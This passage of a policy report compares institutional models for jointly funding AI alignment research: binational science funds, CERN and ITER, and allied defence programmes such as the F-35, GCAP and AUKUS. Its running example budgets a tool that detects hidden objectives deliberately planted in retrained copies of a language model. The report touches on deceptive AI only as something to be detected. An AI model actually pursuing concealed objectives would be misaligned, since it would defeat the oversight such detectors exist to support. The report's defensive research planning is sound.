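The three foundations commissioned an evaluation from the Economic Strategy Institute, a Washington think tank, when they wanted more money from Congress. *A Certain Future for the U.S.-Israel Technology Partnership*, written in about 2012, draws on earlier evaluations and more than 100 interviews. It estimates that the funds had created 18,000 to 50,000 American jobs and recommends that the US government contribute more.

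The job estimate assumes one job for every $200,000 of economic benefit. BIRD's projects had produced an estimated $5 billion of sales in the United States, which would mean 25,000 jobs. But some companies would have developed the same product without a grant, or a different one that sold as well, and the institute did not compare them with similar companies that received no grant. Its 600% figure for BIRD's return on investment has the same problem.

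The scientific evidence is also weaker than it looks. The institute lists 38 Nobel laureates who took part in BSF projects, but three of them had won their prizes before the BSF existed. The strongest example is the 2004 chemistry prize, which two Israelis and an American shared for discovering how cells mark proteins for destruction. The BSF had supported their collaboration for about 15 years.

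A better evaluation would compare the proposals just above the BSF's funding line with those just below it. The two groups should be similar in quality, so any later difference in their published work would probably be due to the grant. The BSF ranks its proposals, so it should have the records to do this.

For now, the best evidence is that both governments have kept the funds going for about 50 years. In October 2020 they revised the terms to remove a rule that had excluded projects in territory Israel captured in 1967, according to The Independent's *US, Israel extend science accords into West Bank settlements*. But they have not increased the BSF's endowment since 1984, so their support has had limits.

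### Dividing 100 million

Suppose A, B and C award their 100 million by competition. They have paid in 60, 30 and 10 million respectively, but funding the best proposals would give 75 million to researchers in A, 15 million to those in B and 10 million to those in C.

If governments A, B and C contribute 60, 30 and 10 million to a joint fund, and the best proposals from their researchers would take 75, 15 and 10 million, a common pot that funds on merit pays out those amounts. B's researchers then receive half of what their government paid. In a virtual pot, each government funds projects at home, so the researchers get 60, 30 and 10 million. This moves 15 million from good proposals in A to weaker ones in B.

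The governments could also use a common pot with a floor, so that each country's researchers receive at least 80% of their government's contribution. B's floor is 24 million, which is 9 million more than its researchers would win without it. The fund takes the 9 million from the lowest-ranked winners in A, the only country that would otherwise get back more than it paid.

| Millions | A's researchers | B's researchers | C's researchers | Moved from the best proposals |
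|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common pot | 75 | 15 | 10 | 0 |
| Common pot with an 80% floor | 66 | 24 | 10 | 9 |
| Virtual pot | 60 | 30 | 10 | 15 |

The virtual pot does worse if the projects cross borders. If every project has teams in all three countries and divides its costs 75:15:10, A's 60 million runs out once the projects have cost 80 million. By then B has spent 12 million and C 8 million, leaving 20 million unspent. Funding the rest of the projects would take another 15 million for A's researchers.

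### Does fair return lower quality?

Fair return is the rule that a country receives work in proportion to what it pays. Its critics argue that it makes a fund pass over better proposals for worse ones. That is true in this example, but the damage depends on how much worse the replacements are:

loss = money moved × shortfall in value

If the extra projects in B are worth 20% less per million than the ones they replace in A, the loss is equivalent to 3 million out of 100 under the virtual pot and 1.8 million under the floor. If they are worth half as much, the losses rise to 7.5 million and 4.5 million.

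The shortfall may be small in a field with many good proposals, because the fund is only replacing the weakest of A's winning proposals with the best of those B would otherwise have lost. Reviewers cannot rank such proposals very precisely. In 2005, for example, the BSF turned down one of that year's Nobel laureates in economics. But alignment researchers are scarce, and if B has only a few good teams, its next-best proposals could be much worse.

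Defenders of fair return reply that treasuries will not pay without it. Suppose B would put only the 15 million it expects to get back into a common pot, shrinking the pot to 85 million. If the winning proposals are all about equally good, a virtual pot with B's full contribution produces at least as much as this smaller common pot, even if B's extra projects are worthless. If those projects are 20% less productive than the others, the virtual pot produces the equivalent of 97 million. Fair return is therefore worth having if it brings in more money than it wastes, and the 3 million lost here is small relative to B's contribution of 30 million.

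The evidence is mixed on whether B would pay less. Canada reserved its money in the Alignment Project for Canadian research. Israel has put new money into the National Science Foundation programme, where it pays only Israeli scientists, while the common endowment of the US-Israel Binational Science Foundation (BSF) has stayed frozen. Both cases support the defenders' claim that B would pay less. However, until 1995 the BSF gave American scientists only travel money, although the United States had paid half the endowment. The United States accepted almost no direct return for more than 20 years because it wanted closer ties with Israel and a stronger Israeli scientific community.

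That history suggests a treasury will give up fair return if it values something else the fund provides. In alignment research, that could be the results. If B has the right to use the detector, it benefits wherever the researchers who built it live. B's ministers may still want to point to jobs at home, so a floor of around 80% is a sensible compromise. The governments should apply it to the total over several years, because a floor on each round would force the fund to accept weak proposals whenever B submitted too few strong ones.

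### Which conditions hold for alignment research

The BSF gives small grants for work that scientists can carry out in their own laboratories and publish. Much alignment research fits this description, including theory, statistical methods for measuring rare failures, and experiments on small open-weight models. The BSF's average grant in its latest round was $296,000 over four years, or $74,000 a year for two teams. That would pay for a student and some computing, but not for large experiments. The Alignment Project's upper limit of £1 million is more realistic for those.

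An endowment would spend the money too slowly. At 5% interest, 100 million would provide 5 million a year indefinitely, but a detector that works in 2028 is worth more than one that works in 2045. The governments should spend the money directly.

BIRD's terms would help only a few alignment projects. A company that sells a monitoring tool to banks could pay royalties, but a university that gives its detector away would owe nothing, and few companies would pay half the cost of a tool with so few customers. BIRD also doesn't get involved in ownership, which leaves the governments with no right to use the results, so an alignment fund would have to add a licence.

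Neither fund has had to secure access to another company's product. The BSF pays only travel costs for scientists who work for companies. An alignment fund that copied its procedures could choose an excellent proposal and then find that the company in A refused to let the researchers record its model's activity. The fund should negotiate access before it opens the competition, with one contract that covers all its grant holders, so that no university has to bargain alone.

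The BSF sends proposals to scientists around the world for review, so its process would not suit classified material. Reviewers in third countries could not see B's prompts or a research plan that described them. The researchers would have to write proposals that made sense without the prompts, and B would pay for the secret test separately. Some proposals will depend too heavily on the secret material for this, and B's cleared staff would have to judge those.

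## Treaty laboratories such as CERN and ITER

A bilateral fund pays scientists who work in existing laboratories. When the work needs a machine that no country wants to build alone, governments sometimes create a treaty laboratory with its own staff, site and budget. The laboratory also has legal personality, so it can own property, sign contracts and employ people in its own name. The best-known examples are CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva, and ITER, the fusion experiment under construction in the south of France. Since 2024 several groups have proposed a "CERN for AI".

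### CERN's constitution

Twelve European states founded CERN, and about 25 belong to it today. Their treaty, the *Convention for the Establishment of a European Organization for Nuclear Research* (1953), provides for research "of a pure scientific and fundamental character", mainly on high-energy particles. CERN may not do work for military requirements, and it must publish its results or otherwise make them generally available. It has also released software, including the original code for the World Wide Web, which it put in the public domain in 1993.

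According to CERN, its former Director-General Rolf Heuer credited these commitments with making the laboratory attractive and keeping collaboration peaceful. He was not a neutral judge, but the claim is plausible because researchers need to publish.

Each member sends up to two delegates to the governing Council and has one vote, however much it pays.

| Decision | Majority needed |
|---|---|
| Ordinary business | More than half of the members voting |
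| The budget | Two-thirds of the members voting |
| A new research programme, or the choice of Director-General | Two-thirds of all members |
| A new member, or a change to the Convention | Every member |

Every three years the Council decides what share each member pays, based on the member's average national income over the latest three years for which statistics are available. The Council can cap the largest share and reduce the contribution of a country with a low income per head. Members pay only for the programmes they take part in. A state that joins late also pays towards equipment already bought, which lowers the other members' contributions. A member that owes more than two years' contributions normally loses its vote.

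Suppose A, B and C have national incomes of 20, 3 and 2 trillion. CERN's formula would divide the 100 million for the detection tool into 80, 12 and 8 million. If they capped A's share at 60%, B and C would pay 24 and 16 million, and could still outvote A on the budget. Being outvoted matters less at CERN, because even Germany, the largest contributor, pays only about a fifth. In a group of three, A would probably refuse a rule that let B and C outvote it.

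CERN's staff may not take instructions from any government. Member states must help people and scientific information move between them, but they keep their own immigration laws and need not share information if they think disclosing it would harm their security. B could therefore join a laboratory with CERN's rules and withhold its test set on security grounds.

### Shared manufacturing at ITER

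Europe pays almost half of ITER's construction costs, and the other six members split the rest equally, at about 9% each, according to ITER (2026). The members contribute mostly components rather than cash, so that their own industries learn to make fusion technology. Congressional Research Service's *ITER* (2025) lists the conditions that the US Congress set in 2005. American firms had to make a share of the high-technology components at least proportionate to the US contribution, which is a form of fair return. The United States also had to have full access to all the data and no liability for other members' cost overruns.

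ITER's members use an accounting currency to compare their contributions. ITER assigns each package of components a value in this currency, and the member that supplies the package receives that value as credit, whatever its factories charge. This divides the work fairly but hides what the machine costs.

It also means that parts from different countries have to fit together. The vacuum vessel, the steel chamber that will surround the hot fuel, has nine sectors, and the members originally planned to make seven in Europe and two in South Korea. *Pull together for fusion*, a commentary on the project's problems, reports that the two contractors used different techniques and tolerances, and that each had to build its own mock-ups. It adds that changing one component forced changes to others, and that discussions between ITER, the members and their suppliers had already cost tens of millions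 of euros.

At least five of the nine sectors later needed repairs, and pipes on the vessel's thermal shield corroded, according to a presentation by ITER's Alain Becoulet. Europe did not finish its last sector until October 2026, according to World Nuclear News' *Europe delivers final ITER vacuum vessel sector* (2026).

### The 2013 management review

The ITER treaty requires an outside review of management every two years. In 2013 a team under William Madia, a former director of two American national laboratories, warned that the project was "in a malaise and could drift out of control", according to Physics Today's *Turmoil at ITER continues* (2014). The team called the leadership weak and criticised relations between the central organisation and the domestic agencies, which buy each member's components. The central staff did not think their own success depended on that of the agencies.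 *How to Manage Such a Complex Program* (Claessens, 2020) quotes the team's finding that an academic culture had "often led to protracted debates", while key decisions "lacked ownership".

National politics also affected appointments. Japan had received the right to name the first Director-General as consolation for losing the site to Europe, and the members let it name the second, Osamu Motojima, as well. Motojima complained that he had sometimes been unable to appoint the best person regardless of nationality. Robert Iotti, who chaired ITER's Council, replied that Motojima had that power but had not always been willing to resist political pressure.

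The team recommended a new Director-General, far fewer senior managers, a realistic schedule and stronger systems engineering to make the parts work together. In February 2014 the Council unanimously approved reforms in response to every recommendation, according to Fusion Power Associates' *ITER Council Focuses on Management* (2014). In March 2015 it appointed Bernard Bigot, a former head of the French atomic energy commission, as Director-General and endorsed an action plan, according to Fusion for Energy's *2014-2015 Progress Report to the Council of the European Union*.

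An Indian team had raised many of the same problems in 2011. By 2014, though, a leading US senator was threatening to cancel the $150 million the government had requested for ITER for the following year. Reviews seem to work better when a member is prepared to stop funding the project.

### ITER's cost and schedule today

ITER's members first expected to finish construction in 2016, but that year they moved the date to 2025 and planned for full operation in 2035. Under the plan announced in 2024, the machine will start operating in 2034 and begin using its intended fuel, deuterium and tritium, in 2039. Physics World reports that this delay adds €5 billion to the cost. EU auditors expect the project to end in 2059, 17 years later than previously expected, according to Science|Business' *Changes in the scope and milestones for ITER*.

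Nobody has a reliable total for ITER's cost. The Congressional Research Service's figures add up to about $20 billion, but the auditors put Europe's contribution alone at €25.8 billion, according to Feore (2026), in *Brussels bets on fusion power*. If that is 45% of the total, the total is about €57 billion. American officials estimated in 2014 that their 9.1% share would cost $3.9 billion to $6.5 billion, which implies a total of $43 billion to $71 billion. These extrapolations are crude because the same component costs more in some countries than in others. ITER's Director-General, Pietro Barabaschi, declined to give a total in 2024, citing the complexity of contributions in kind.

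Recent progress has been better, though it is measured against a plan that had just added years to the schedule. Work in 2024 and 2025 was slightly ahead of schedule and below planned spending, according to ITER (2025). In July 2026 engineers installed the sixth of nine large modules of the reactor's core almost six months early (World Nuclear News' *In pictures* (2026)). They installed the seventh in late November, and the last two should follow by mid-2027, according to Voltgrid News' *ITER Installs 7th of 9 Tokamak Modules in 1,400-Tonne Lift* (2026).

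Contributions in kind are probably not the only cause of ITER's problems, even though CERN's members pay mainly in cash and the laboratory decides what to buy. ITER's engineers are also building many components that nobody had made before. CERN's largest detectors contain parts from dozens of countries too, and those parts fit together well enough for physicists to find the Higgs boson in 2012. One difference may be that the physicists who built the detectors were also going to use them.

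The example project looks more like ITER than CERN, because its partners contribute more than money. They should agree in advance how much credit each contribution earns. They also need one technical director who can order changes when contributions don't work together, such as when B's prompts are in a format the company's software can't read.

### Proposals for a CERN for AI

In July 2024, European Commission president Ursula von der Leyen promised a European AI Research Council "where we can pool all of our resources", as CERN does, according to The Next Web's *CERN for AI may be the EU's 'last chance'* (2024). People have since used "CERN for AI" to mean quite different institutions.

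The most detailed plans come from the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank. Its *CERN for AI*, published in September 2024, argues that competitive general-purpose models need more investment than any single European government or company can afford. The proposed institute would build such models, make "trustworthy AI" its core mission, and pursue several research approaches at once. The think tank's *EU needs a CERN moment* puts the cost at €30 billion to €35 billion over three years, more than the auditors expect Europe to pay for ITER over several decades.

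*Building CERN for AI*, a 2025 design from the think tank Centre for Future Generations, models its proposed institution on ARPA, the American defence research agency whose programme managers back risky projects and stop those that fail. At CERN, by contrast, two-thirds of all the members must approve a new programme.

The EU's science advisers instead backed an institute to help scientists in other fields use AI, and thought it might not be fully running until 2028, according to Science|Business. The Commission's Resource for AI Science in Europe (RAISE) is also mainly about using AI in science. The Centre for Future Generations argued in its response that Europe's deeper problem is a lack of trustworthy AI of its own.

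The main alternative to these plans is an American-led project. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes a public-private partnership in which the United States, its allies and AI companies train frontier models together at highly secure sites. It would start with a pilot, grow gradually, absorb the remaining frontier projects and eventually seek agreements with adversaries. Belfield argues that a joint project could be safer, more legitimate and less prone to misuse than one run by a technology company or a single state. Access to advanced chips would give partners a reason to join.

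| Proposal | Main activity | Alignment research |
|---|---|---|
| Centre for Future Generations' institute | Building general-purpose models | Part of the core mission |
| EU science advisers' institute, and RAISE | Using AI in science | Not the main purpose |
| Belfield's allied partnership | Building frontier models | One aim of a joint project |
| *Compute for Good* | Using Europe's existing supercomputers | Funding for evaluations and trustworthy AI research |

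Only *Compute for Good* proposes supporting alignment research without building a new frontier model. It recommends giving the EU's AI Office its own computing fund for evaluating frontier systems and using Europe's existing "AI factories" to test what a CERN for AI could look like. The two largest proposals would create another frontier developer, which would need alignment research of its own.

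### Does alignment research need its own CERN?

The case for a treaty laboratory devoted to alignment research rests on five claims:

1. The research needs a facility that no state would build alone.
2. The results lose no value when the members share them.
3. No member has a military reason to withhold its work.
4. No company owns the thing that the researchers need to study.
5. Governments can agree a treaty and open the laboratory in time.

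All five were broadly true of particle physics in the 1950s. For alignment research, they hold only in part.

#### What the example project would spend on computing

Running a language model takes about two calculations per weight for each token, and training it takes about six. Assume the company's model has a trillion weights, and a rented AI chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful calculations a second for $3 an hour. The team records 10 million replies of 1,000 tokens each. It also has 20 copies of the model retrained to give them hidden objectives, using a billion tokens per copy.

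| Task | Calculations | Chip-hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Record 10 million replies | 2 × 10²² | 14,000 | $42,000 |
| Retrain 20 copies | 1.2 × 10²³ | 83,000 | $250,000 |
| Do both ten times over, to allow for failures | 1.4 × 10²⁴ | 970,000 | $2.9 million |
| Train a new model with 10²⁶ calculations | 10²⁶ | 69 million | $210 million |

The project could repeat all of its experiments ten times for about 3% of its budget, if the 100 million is in dollars. Spread evenly over two years, the work would use about 55 chips continuously. The team would sometimes need at least 200, because the data for fully retraining such a large model doesn't fit on fewer, but it could rent them. Even if the company charged ten times the assumed price, computing would cost less than a third of the budget.

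Training a new model would cost twice the whole budget, and today's frontier models probably took more than 10²⁶ calculations to train. Belfield expects that a run of 2 × 10²⁹ calculations may be possible by 2030, after hundreds of billions of dollars of investment. At the prices assumed here, such a run would cost about $420 billion, which roughly agrees with Belfield's estimate.

The example project therefore doesn't need a shared facility for its computing, though it may need a secure site. Some questions, such as how a model acquires a hidden objective that nobody planted, require control of the whole training process, but researchers can begin studying them with smaller models. At these prices, a run with 10²⁴ calculations costs about $2 million, so the project could afford ten. It would have to show that the results carry over to larger models before anyone could use such questions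 to justify a multibillion-dollar laboratory.

#### Sharing results

Most alignment methods are at least as useful to their inventors after others adopt them. The model-building proposals depend partly on results that become less useful to their inventors once others have them. The Centre for Future Generations' *Why the Commission must think bigger on CERN for AI* argues that a European institute could bring the EU a multi-trillion-euro share of the market. An institute that had to publish everything it produced, as CERN does, would give much of that advantage to its competitors.

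The think tank's answer is a public-private model, which would bring in companies' money and give them a stake in the results. But the EU's supercomputing partnership, which was supposed to raise €900 million from private partners between 2021 and 2027, had raised less than €3 million (0.3%) by the end of 2024, according to the auditors' report. A laboratory that only did alignment research would have less to sell, but it could adopt CERN's duty to publish without giving up much income.

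#### Military interests

*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) describes why governments see advanced AI as a military asset. Some analysts fear that AI could find a country's submarines or missile launchers and so weaken its nuclear deterrent. In 2024 a US congressional commission recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to develop artificial general intelligence. A government that sees AI this way will not want to put its best models in an international laboratory.

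CERN's founders also faced military secrecy, which was strictest in nuclear research. They chose a branch of that research with little military use and let each member keep its own secrets. An alignment laboratory could similarly study how training shapes a model's goals and leave tests of hacking ability to national institutes. This division would be imperfect because armies also want reliable models.

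Belfield would limit the partnership to allies at first, which rivals might see as an attempt to lock in an American lead. One study in Hatz's review concludes that this suspicion led the Soviet Union to reject the Baruch Plan, a proposal for international control of atomic energy after the Second World War. Rendall and his co-authors prefer cooperation on safety, which suits an alignment laboratory better than one that trains frontier models, since members could share safety methods without sharing the models.

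#### The company's model

The Centre for Future Generations proposes building a European model to avoid depending on a company's. Researchers could examine it from the start of training, but their findings might not apply to the American models that most people use.

Belfield would bring the companies into the partnership. That could solve the problem of access, but an American-led project would leave allies exposed to another order like the one in June 2026 unless the treaty prevented such orders. The United States insisted on full access to ITER's data before joining, and allies could likewise demand full access to the models.

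#### The time a treaty takes

In *An account of the origin and beginnings of CERN*, Kowarski traces the idea for the laboratory to a message that the French physicist Louis de Broglie sent to a conference in 1949. European states signed a provisional agreement in February 1952 and the full Convention in July 1953, according to CVCE's *The European Organisation for Nuclear Research*. The Convention came into force in September 1954, and the first accelerator started in 1957. ITER's treaty came into force in 2007, 27 years before the machine is due to start.

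If A, B and C signed a provisional agreement in January 2027 and then moved as fast as CERN's founders did, their treaty would take effect in about August 2029. A laboratory designed to study a particular model would be obsolete before it opened, but one designed to study a long-term question, such as how to measure rare failures, might still be useful.

One advantage of a treaty over quicker arrangements is that it is hard to abandon. Euronews' *Europe has cut ties with Russia* (2026) reports that Russia still has a role in ITER despite EU sanctions. This durability would be valuable to a project that depends on American models, but a government could still withhold the models while remaining a member.

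The provisional agreement is the part of CERN's history most worth copying. It set up a temporary council that planned the laboratory and accepted contributions while governments negotiated and ratified the full treaty. A, B and C could sign a similar agreement for three years, rent computers, and hire a small staff at an existing institute. If the researchers found they needed to train their own large models, the governments could begin negotiating a permanent laboratory with some evidence of what it should contain.

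## Joint defence development programmes

When governments develop weapons together, their defence ministries usually sign a memorandum of understanding and hire companies to do the work. They seldom set up a laboratory like CERN. The ministries expect from the start to exchange secrets, which makes these programmes an obvious model for a project that needs B's classified prompts.

### The legal structure of a defence programme

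The memorandum contains the standing rules for cooperation between the ministries. Each project has its own project arrangement, a shorter document that sets the scope, budget and duration. For a second project, the ministries only have to negotiate a new arrangement.

American memoranda commonly include the following clauses.

| Clause | Usual content | Effect on the detection tool |
|---|---|---|
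| Cost shares | Each side's money, plus an agreed value for what it contributes in kind | B could ask for credit for its test set |
| Use of information | Each ministry may use foreground information free of charge for defence purposes, and background information only for the project | B's army could run the detector, but its tax office might not be allowed to |
| Transfer to third parties | A partner needs the others' written consent to pass on results or sell equipment that contains them | Publishing the training code would need all three governments' consent |
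| Security | Existing security agreements govern classified material | B keeps control of its prompts |

Two of these defaults are bad for alignment research. "Defence purposes" excludes most of the ministries that will buy AI systems, as well as civilian institutes like UK AISI. The transfer clause makes secrecy the default, because one government can keep a result from the public by not replying to a request to release it. A, B and C would have to change "defence purposes" to "government purposes" and add permission to publish to the transfer clause.

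American law also makes it harder to share costs unequally. Since 2021 the Pentagon has needed a written finding of strategic value before it can join a cooperative research project with unequal cost shares. GAO's *International Agreements* (2026) reports that until fiscal year 2023, officials approved "equitable" shares, which could differ between partners. Pentagon lawyers then began advising that shares had to be equal unless the Secretary of Defense or a delegate approved otherwise. The armed services were not generally told, and the written guidance did not change until 2026. The services had to renegotiate several projects, and some foreign partners dropped out because they couldn't afford an equal share. Under the same rule, A's minister or a delegate would have to approve the 60:30:10 split. Otherwise C would have to pay 33 million instead of 10 million.

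The reviews are also slow. After the service concerned has done its own review, the Pentagon's central offices aim to finish theirs within 90 days but typically take 3 to 15 months. They sent back about half of the draft memoranda and project agreements for significant revision between 2023 and 2025. In January 2025 they paused some arrangements for at least six months to check them against the new administration's priorities.

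Over five years the services set up 303 arrangements worth $64 billion. The annual value fell by 87%, though the number fell by only about a fifth from its peak. A single agreement can be worth billions, so a few large ones probably explain much of the drop in value.

### The F-35

Eight countries paid to help the United States develop the F-35 fighter. They joined in 2001 and 2002 at one of three levels.

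| Level | Countries | Paid towards development | What it bought |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Britain | About $2 billion | A say in the aircraft's requirements and about ten people in the programme office |
| 2 | Italy, the Netherlands | About $1 billion and $800 million | A few people in the office and less influence |
| 3 | Australia, Canada, Denmark, Norway, Turkey | Roughly $110 million to $175 million each | One person in the office and early information about the aircraft |

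No level of partnership guaranteed a share of the work. Companies in the partner countries had to compete for contracts, so the programme had no fair-return rule, at least formally. The United States paid for most of the development and nearly all of the cost overruns.

The partner countries helped pay to develop the F-35 but did not receive its source code, which runs to millions of lines and controls almost everything the aircraft does. A country without the code has to ask the United States for any substantial change. In March 2006 the British procurement minister, Lord Drayson, told US senators that Britain would not buy the aircraft unless it could operate and upgrade it independently. Two months later President Bush and Prime Minister Blair promised that Britain would have "operational sovereignty". In 2009, however, an official in the programme told Reuters that no partner would get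 the code.

Under a compromise, Britain, Australia and Canada set up a joint laboratory at an air base in Florida to write their own mission data, the files that help the aircraft recognise enemy radars and other threats. They control the part that changes most often, but they still have to wait for changes to the main software. Britain was the only Level 1 partner, but its National Audit Office reported in 2025 that two important British missiles would not be ready for use on the aircraft until the early 2030s, partly because the international programme had given one of them low priority.

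Israel did not join the development programme at any level, but it negotiated the right to install its own electronic warfare equipment. A country's freedom to modify its aircraft therefore depended at least as much on its bargaining power as on its tier.

### Two European fighters

Japan had a similar experience in the 1980s, when the United States withheld flight-control software for a fighter the two countries were developing together. In the Global Combat Air Programme (GCAP), Japan, Britain and Italy each want to be able to modify the aircraft without asking the other two. This requires much more sharing than the F-35 does. Japan can fit a new missile on its own only if it understands software and components that British or Italian companies designed, including some of those companies' background information.

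The three countries set up an agency by treaty to act as the single customer. It buys from Edgewing, a company owned equally by the three countries' industries. In July 2026 the agency gave Edgewing an 18-month contract worth £4.6 billion (Kington, 2026, *Multibillion-dollar contract secures ‘major step forward’ for GCAP fighter jet*). Edgewing opened its first engineering site in Turin that October, and British and Japanese sites were due to follow within months (West, 2026, *Edgewing opens first GCAP engineering site in Turin*).

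Funding arrived late despite the treaty. Britain delayed its defence investment plan for months, and Kington reports that Japan's prime minister threatened to cancel a visit over the delay. The partners kept the work going with a £686 million stop-gap contract that expired on June 30. Britain published the plan that day, with £8.6 billion for the aircraft over four years. The aircraft is not due until 2035, so nobody yet knows whether the partners will let one another modify it in practice.

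France, Germany and Spain did worse with their Future Combat Air System. On June 8, 2026, France and Germany abandoned the joint fighter at the centre of the programme, which they had launched in 2017. AFP's *France, Germany abandon joint fighter jet project* (2026) reports a German official as saying that the two leaders had accepted that the companies would not be able to agree. The governments plan to keep the network meant to connect aircraft and drones. Within two days, Airbus was preparing to lead its own German-backed fighter project, according to Euronews' *German-led fighter jet consortium launches after FCAS collapse* (2026).

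The French company Dassault was supposed to lead work on the fighter, but Airbus represented both Germany and Spain, which gave it two of the three national shares. Dassault wanted more authority over the design and the suppliers, and it refused to hand over know-how from its earlier aircraft. France also needed the fighter to carry nuclear weapons and land on an aircraft carrier, while Germany did not.

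These two programmes don't show that equal ownership works better than a lead company, because GCAP's partners also wanted more similar aircraft and two cases are too few to separate the explanations. The warning about background information is more useful for the example project. The company in A is in a similar position to Dassault, with the most valuable know-how and the least need of its partners. The governments should find out what the company will share before they divide the work.

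### AUKUS Pillar II

AUKUS, best known for its submarines, also covers advanced technologies under Pillar II, where one of eight working groups deals with AI and autonomy. In April 2023 the three countries flew a mixed group of drones in England, exchanged AI models and retrained some of them during the flight. Later that year they tested whether robotic vehicles could finish a mission and stay connected while an opponent interfered, as Parliament of Australia's *Chapter 4* describes.

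These trials show that allies can exchange working models, at least small ones that their governments or contractors control. The published accounts do not cover hidden objectives. A vehicle that keeps going when someone jams its signal is robust, but this does not show that its model pursues what its users intend.

The AI work is also small. A senior British officer told the House of Commons Defence Committee in December 2025 that the AI and autonomy programmes had awarded 10 contracts worth £13 million, about half of what the Alignment Project made available (*Oral evidence*, 2025). The officer's best examples of progress were at sea, where operators with a laptop in Australia had controlled a British uncrewed submarine, Excalibur, and an Australian one. One committee member objected that the two countries had bought different vessels from different companies, and that getting them to communicate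 was a modest result. The officer defended the collaboration but conceded that "we are not scaling these things yet".

In its April 2026 report, the committee called progress on Pillar II "inadequate" and said it was "rapidly losing credibility", according to Beyond the Vote's *8th Report* (2026), a summary of the findings. It recommended admitting no new partners until the three original partners had produced tangible results.

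RAND Australia, part of an American research organisation, gave the Australian parliament a plausible explanation: the three governments had no established way to choose a problem and pay for work on it together. Each followed its own priorities, and officials dealt with bureaucratic barriers one at a time, usually successfully. The United States Studies Centre's *AUKUS Pillar II is failing in its mission* similarly argues that the partners should have begun with a specific need instead of a list of technologies.

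The partners have since narrowed their aims. On May 30, 2026, they announced their first "signature project", to deliver sensors and other payloads for uncrewed submarines from 2027 (Australian Department of Defence, *AUKUS advanced capabilities*). In September, Excalibur launched an unarmed torpedo that the United States and Australia had developed (Rafidiarimanda, *The first Signature Project under Pillar 2 making headway*, 2026). A larger demonstration of crewed and autonomous systems followed off California in October.

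Trials are a poor measure of success, though. ASPI's *Making AUKUS Pillar 2 deliver* (2026), a summary of proposals by Bryce Barros, recommends measuring how well equipment meets an agreed requirement and how long it takes to reach its first users. An alignment project could use the same measures. For example, A, B and C could agree that the detector must catch 90% of planted objectives while wrongly flagging no more than 1% of clean models, and count the months until a ministry in each country is using it.

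Pillar II would still be an awkward fit for that project. In December 2025 the ministers decided to focus on "near-term warfighting objectives", according to a statement from the US Department of War, so a detector for commercial chatbots would have to compete with torpedoes for money and attention.

### Does joint development cost more?

In 2013 Mark Lorell and colleagues at RAND studied whether the American armed services save money by developing aircraft together. They compared several programmes and found that, nine years into full development, costs had risen above the original estimates by an average of 65% in joint programmes and 24% in single-service ones. They also modelled three separate fighters that the services might have built instead of the F-35. The F-35 had the higher lifetime cost under every plausible assumption they tried, mainly because it was difficult to meet the needs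 of three services with one basic design.

The study compares only a few programmes, and the joint ones include some unusually difficult aircraft, such as the V-22, which tilts its rotors to take off vertically. Cost growth is also an imperfect measure, because a programme with a realistic first estimate will seem to perform better than an equally expensive one with an optimistic estimate. The partners were armed services of one country, so the study does not measure the cost of working with foreign governments.

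Defence economists such as Keith Hartley have used a rule of thumb for that. If n countries develop something together,

joint cost = cost for one country alone × √n

Four countries would therefore pay twice as much in total as one country, but half as much each. If the rule held for the example project, A could have built the detection tool alone for about 58 million, compared with the joint cost of 100 million. A pays 60 million, so it would lose 2 million by sharing, while B would save 28 million and C 48 million. A would join only if the prompts, the researchers and the second opinions were worth more than 2 million to it.

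A companion rule multiplies the time by the cube root of n, which would stretch a two-year project to almost three years. For a detector, the delay might matter more than the cost.

Both rules summarise experience with European weapons programmes rather than controlled comparisons. Nobody builds a single-country version of a joint aircraft, so analysts have to guess what one would have cost. Advocates' estimates of the savings from cooperation are also rough. The European Commission has estimated that Europe's failure to cooperate on defence wastes between €25 billion and €100 billion a year, mainly through duplication.

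The penalty is probably smaller in research. Partners in an aircraft programme have to share one airframe, whereas A and B can use the same training code with different test sets. A second assembly line is usually wasteful, but two teams that build detectors in different ways can find each other's mistakes. However, joint research doesn't offer the lower unit price that aircraft partners count on from a long production run, because software costs almost nothing to copy. It also still has the costs of meetings, security and incompatible formats.

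### Are defence programmes the right model because they handle secrets?

The argument for copying joint defence development programmes is that alignment research on frontier models involves secrets, and only these programmes let allies work on secrets together. The BSF could not send B's prompts to its reviewers, and CERN has to publish its results.

The most important secret in the example is the company's model, and companies already let outsiders study their models under ordinary contracts, as Anthropic did with METR. Defence ministries have the clearances, secure networks and legal agreements that B would want, but a memorandum between ministries does not bind a company that isn't their contractor. A could make the company a contractor, but the company would probably ask for a high price, and its foreign engineers might lose access to the work.

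Defence programmes also share less than their reputation suggests. F-35 partners received aircraft, data files and a voice in the requirements, but not the means to change the main software. Alignment researchers need that kind of access to refit a detector to each new model. GCAP's partners have promised each other more access, but have not yet had to provide it.

Joint defence programmes are also slow. A fighter takes decades to develop under any arrangement, so approval time is a fairer comparison for a detector than development time. Anthropic replaced Mythos 5.1 after ten weeks, and even the fastest typical Pentagon review takes longer than that. The AUKUS exemption from arms export licences removes a different delay.

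The F-35 programme is also discouraging for junior partners. Britain invested $2 billion and still has to wait years for the software changes its missiles need, so C can't expect quick service when it contributes 10 million.

The argument therefore supports a defence arrangement for little more than the secret test. Under an existing memorandum, B's ministry could sign a project arrangement with A's for the trials on its prompts. The open research would stay separate, as in the International Technology Alliances, so C's researchers could build the detector while the ministries approved the trials.

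### Tiers for A, B and C

If A, B and C copied the F-35 programme's partnership levels, A would hold the training code, B would help to set the requirements, and C would receive a fitted detector and a staff position in the project office. C's government could not modify the detector, even though C's researchers had built it.

There is no good reason to ration the code this way, because giving C a copy leaves A and B with just as much. But time at the secure site has to be divided, since two teams can't use the same computers at once. Suppose the site has 40 weeks available for the governments' own tests, and the project office has ten posts.

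| | A (60 million) | B (30 million) | C (10 million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector and training code | Full use, with the right to alter them | The same | The same |
| Weeks for its own tests | 24 | 12 | 4 |
| Posts in the project office | 6 | 3 | 1 |
| B's classified prompts | What B releases to A | All | What B releases to C |

The weeks C's researchers spend building the detector should not count against C's four, because that work benefits everyone. No payment can buy access to the prompts.

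A's treasury may object to paying six times as much as C for the same software. A gets six times the testing, and a company in A learns how to repair its model. These benefits only partly answer the objection, because under these rules C could have offered 2 million and still received the code. The governments should therefore set a minimum contribution for full rights, and let C meet part of it by supplying researchers.

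## Rules for deciding, managing and leaving

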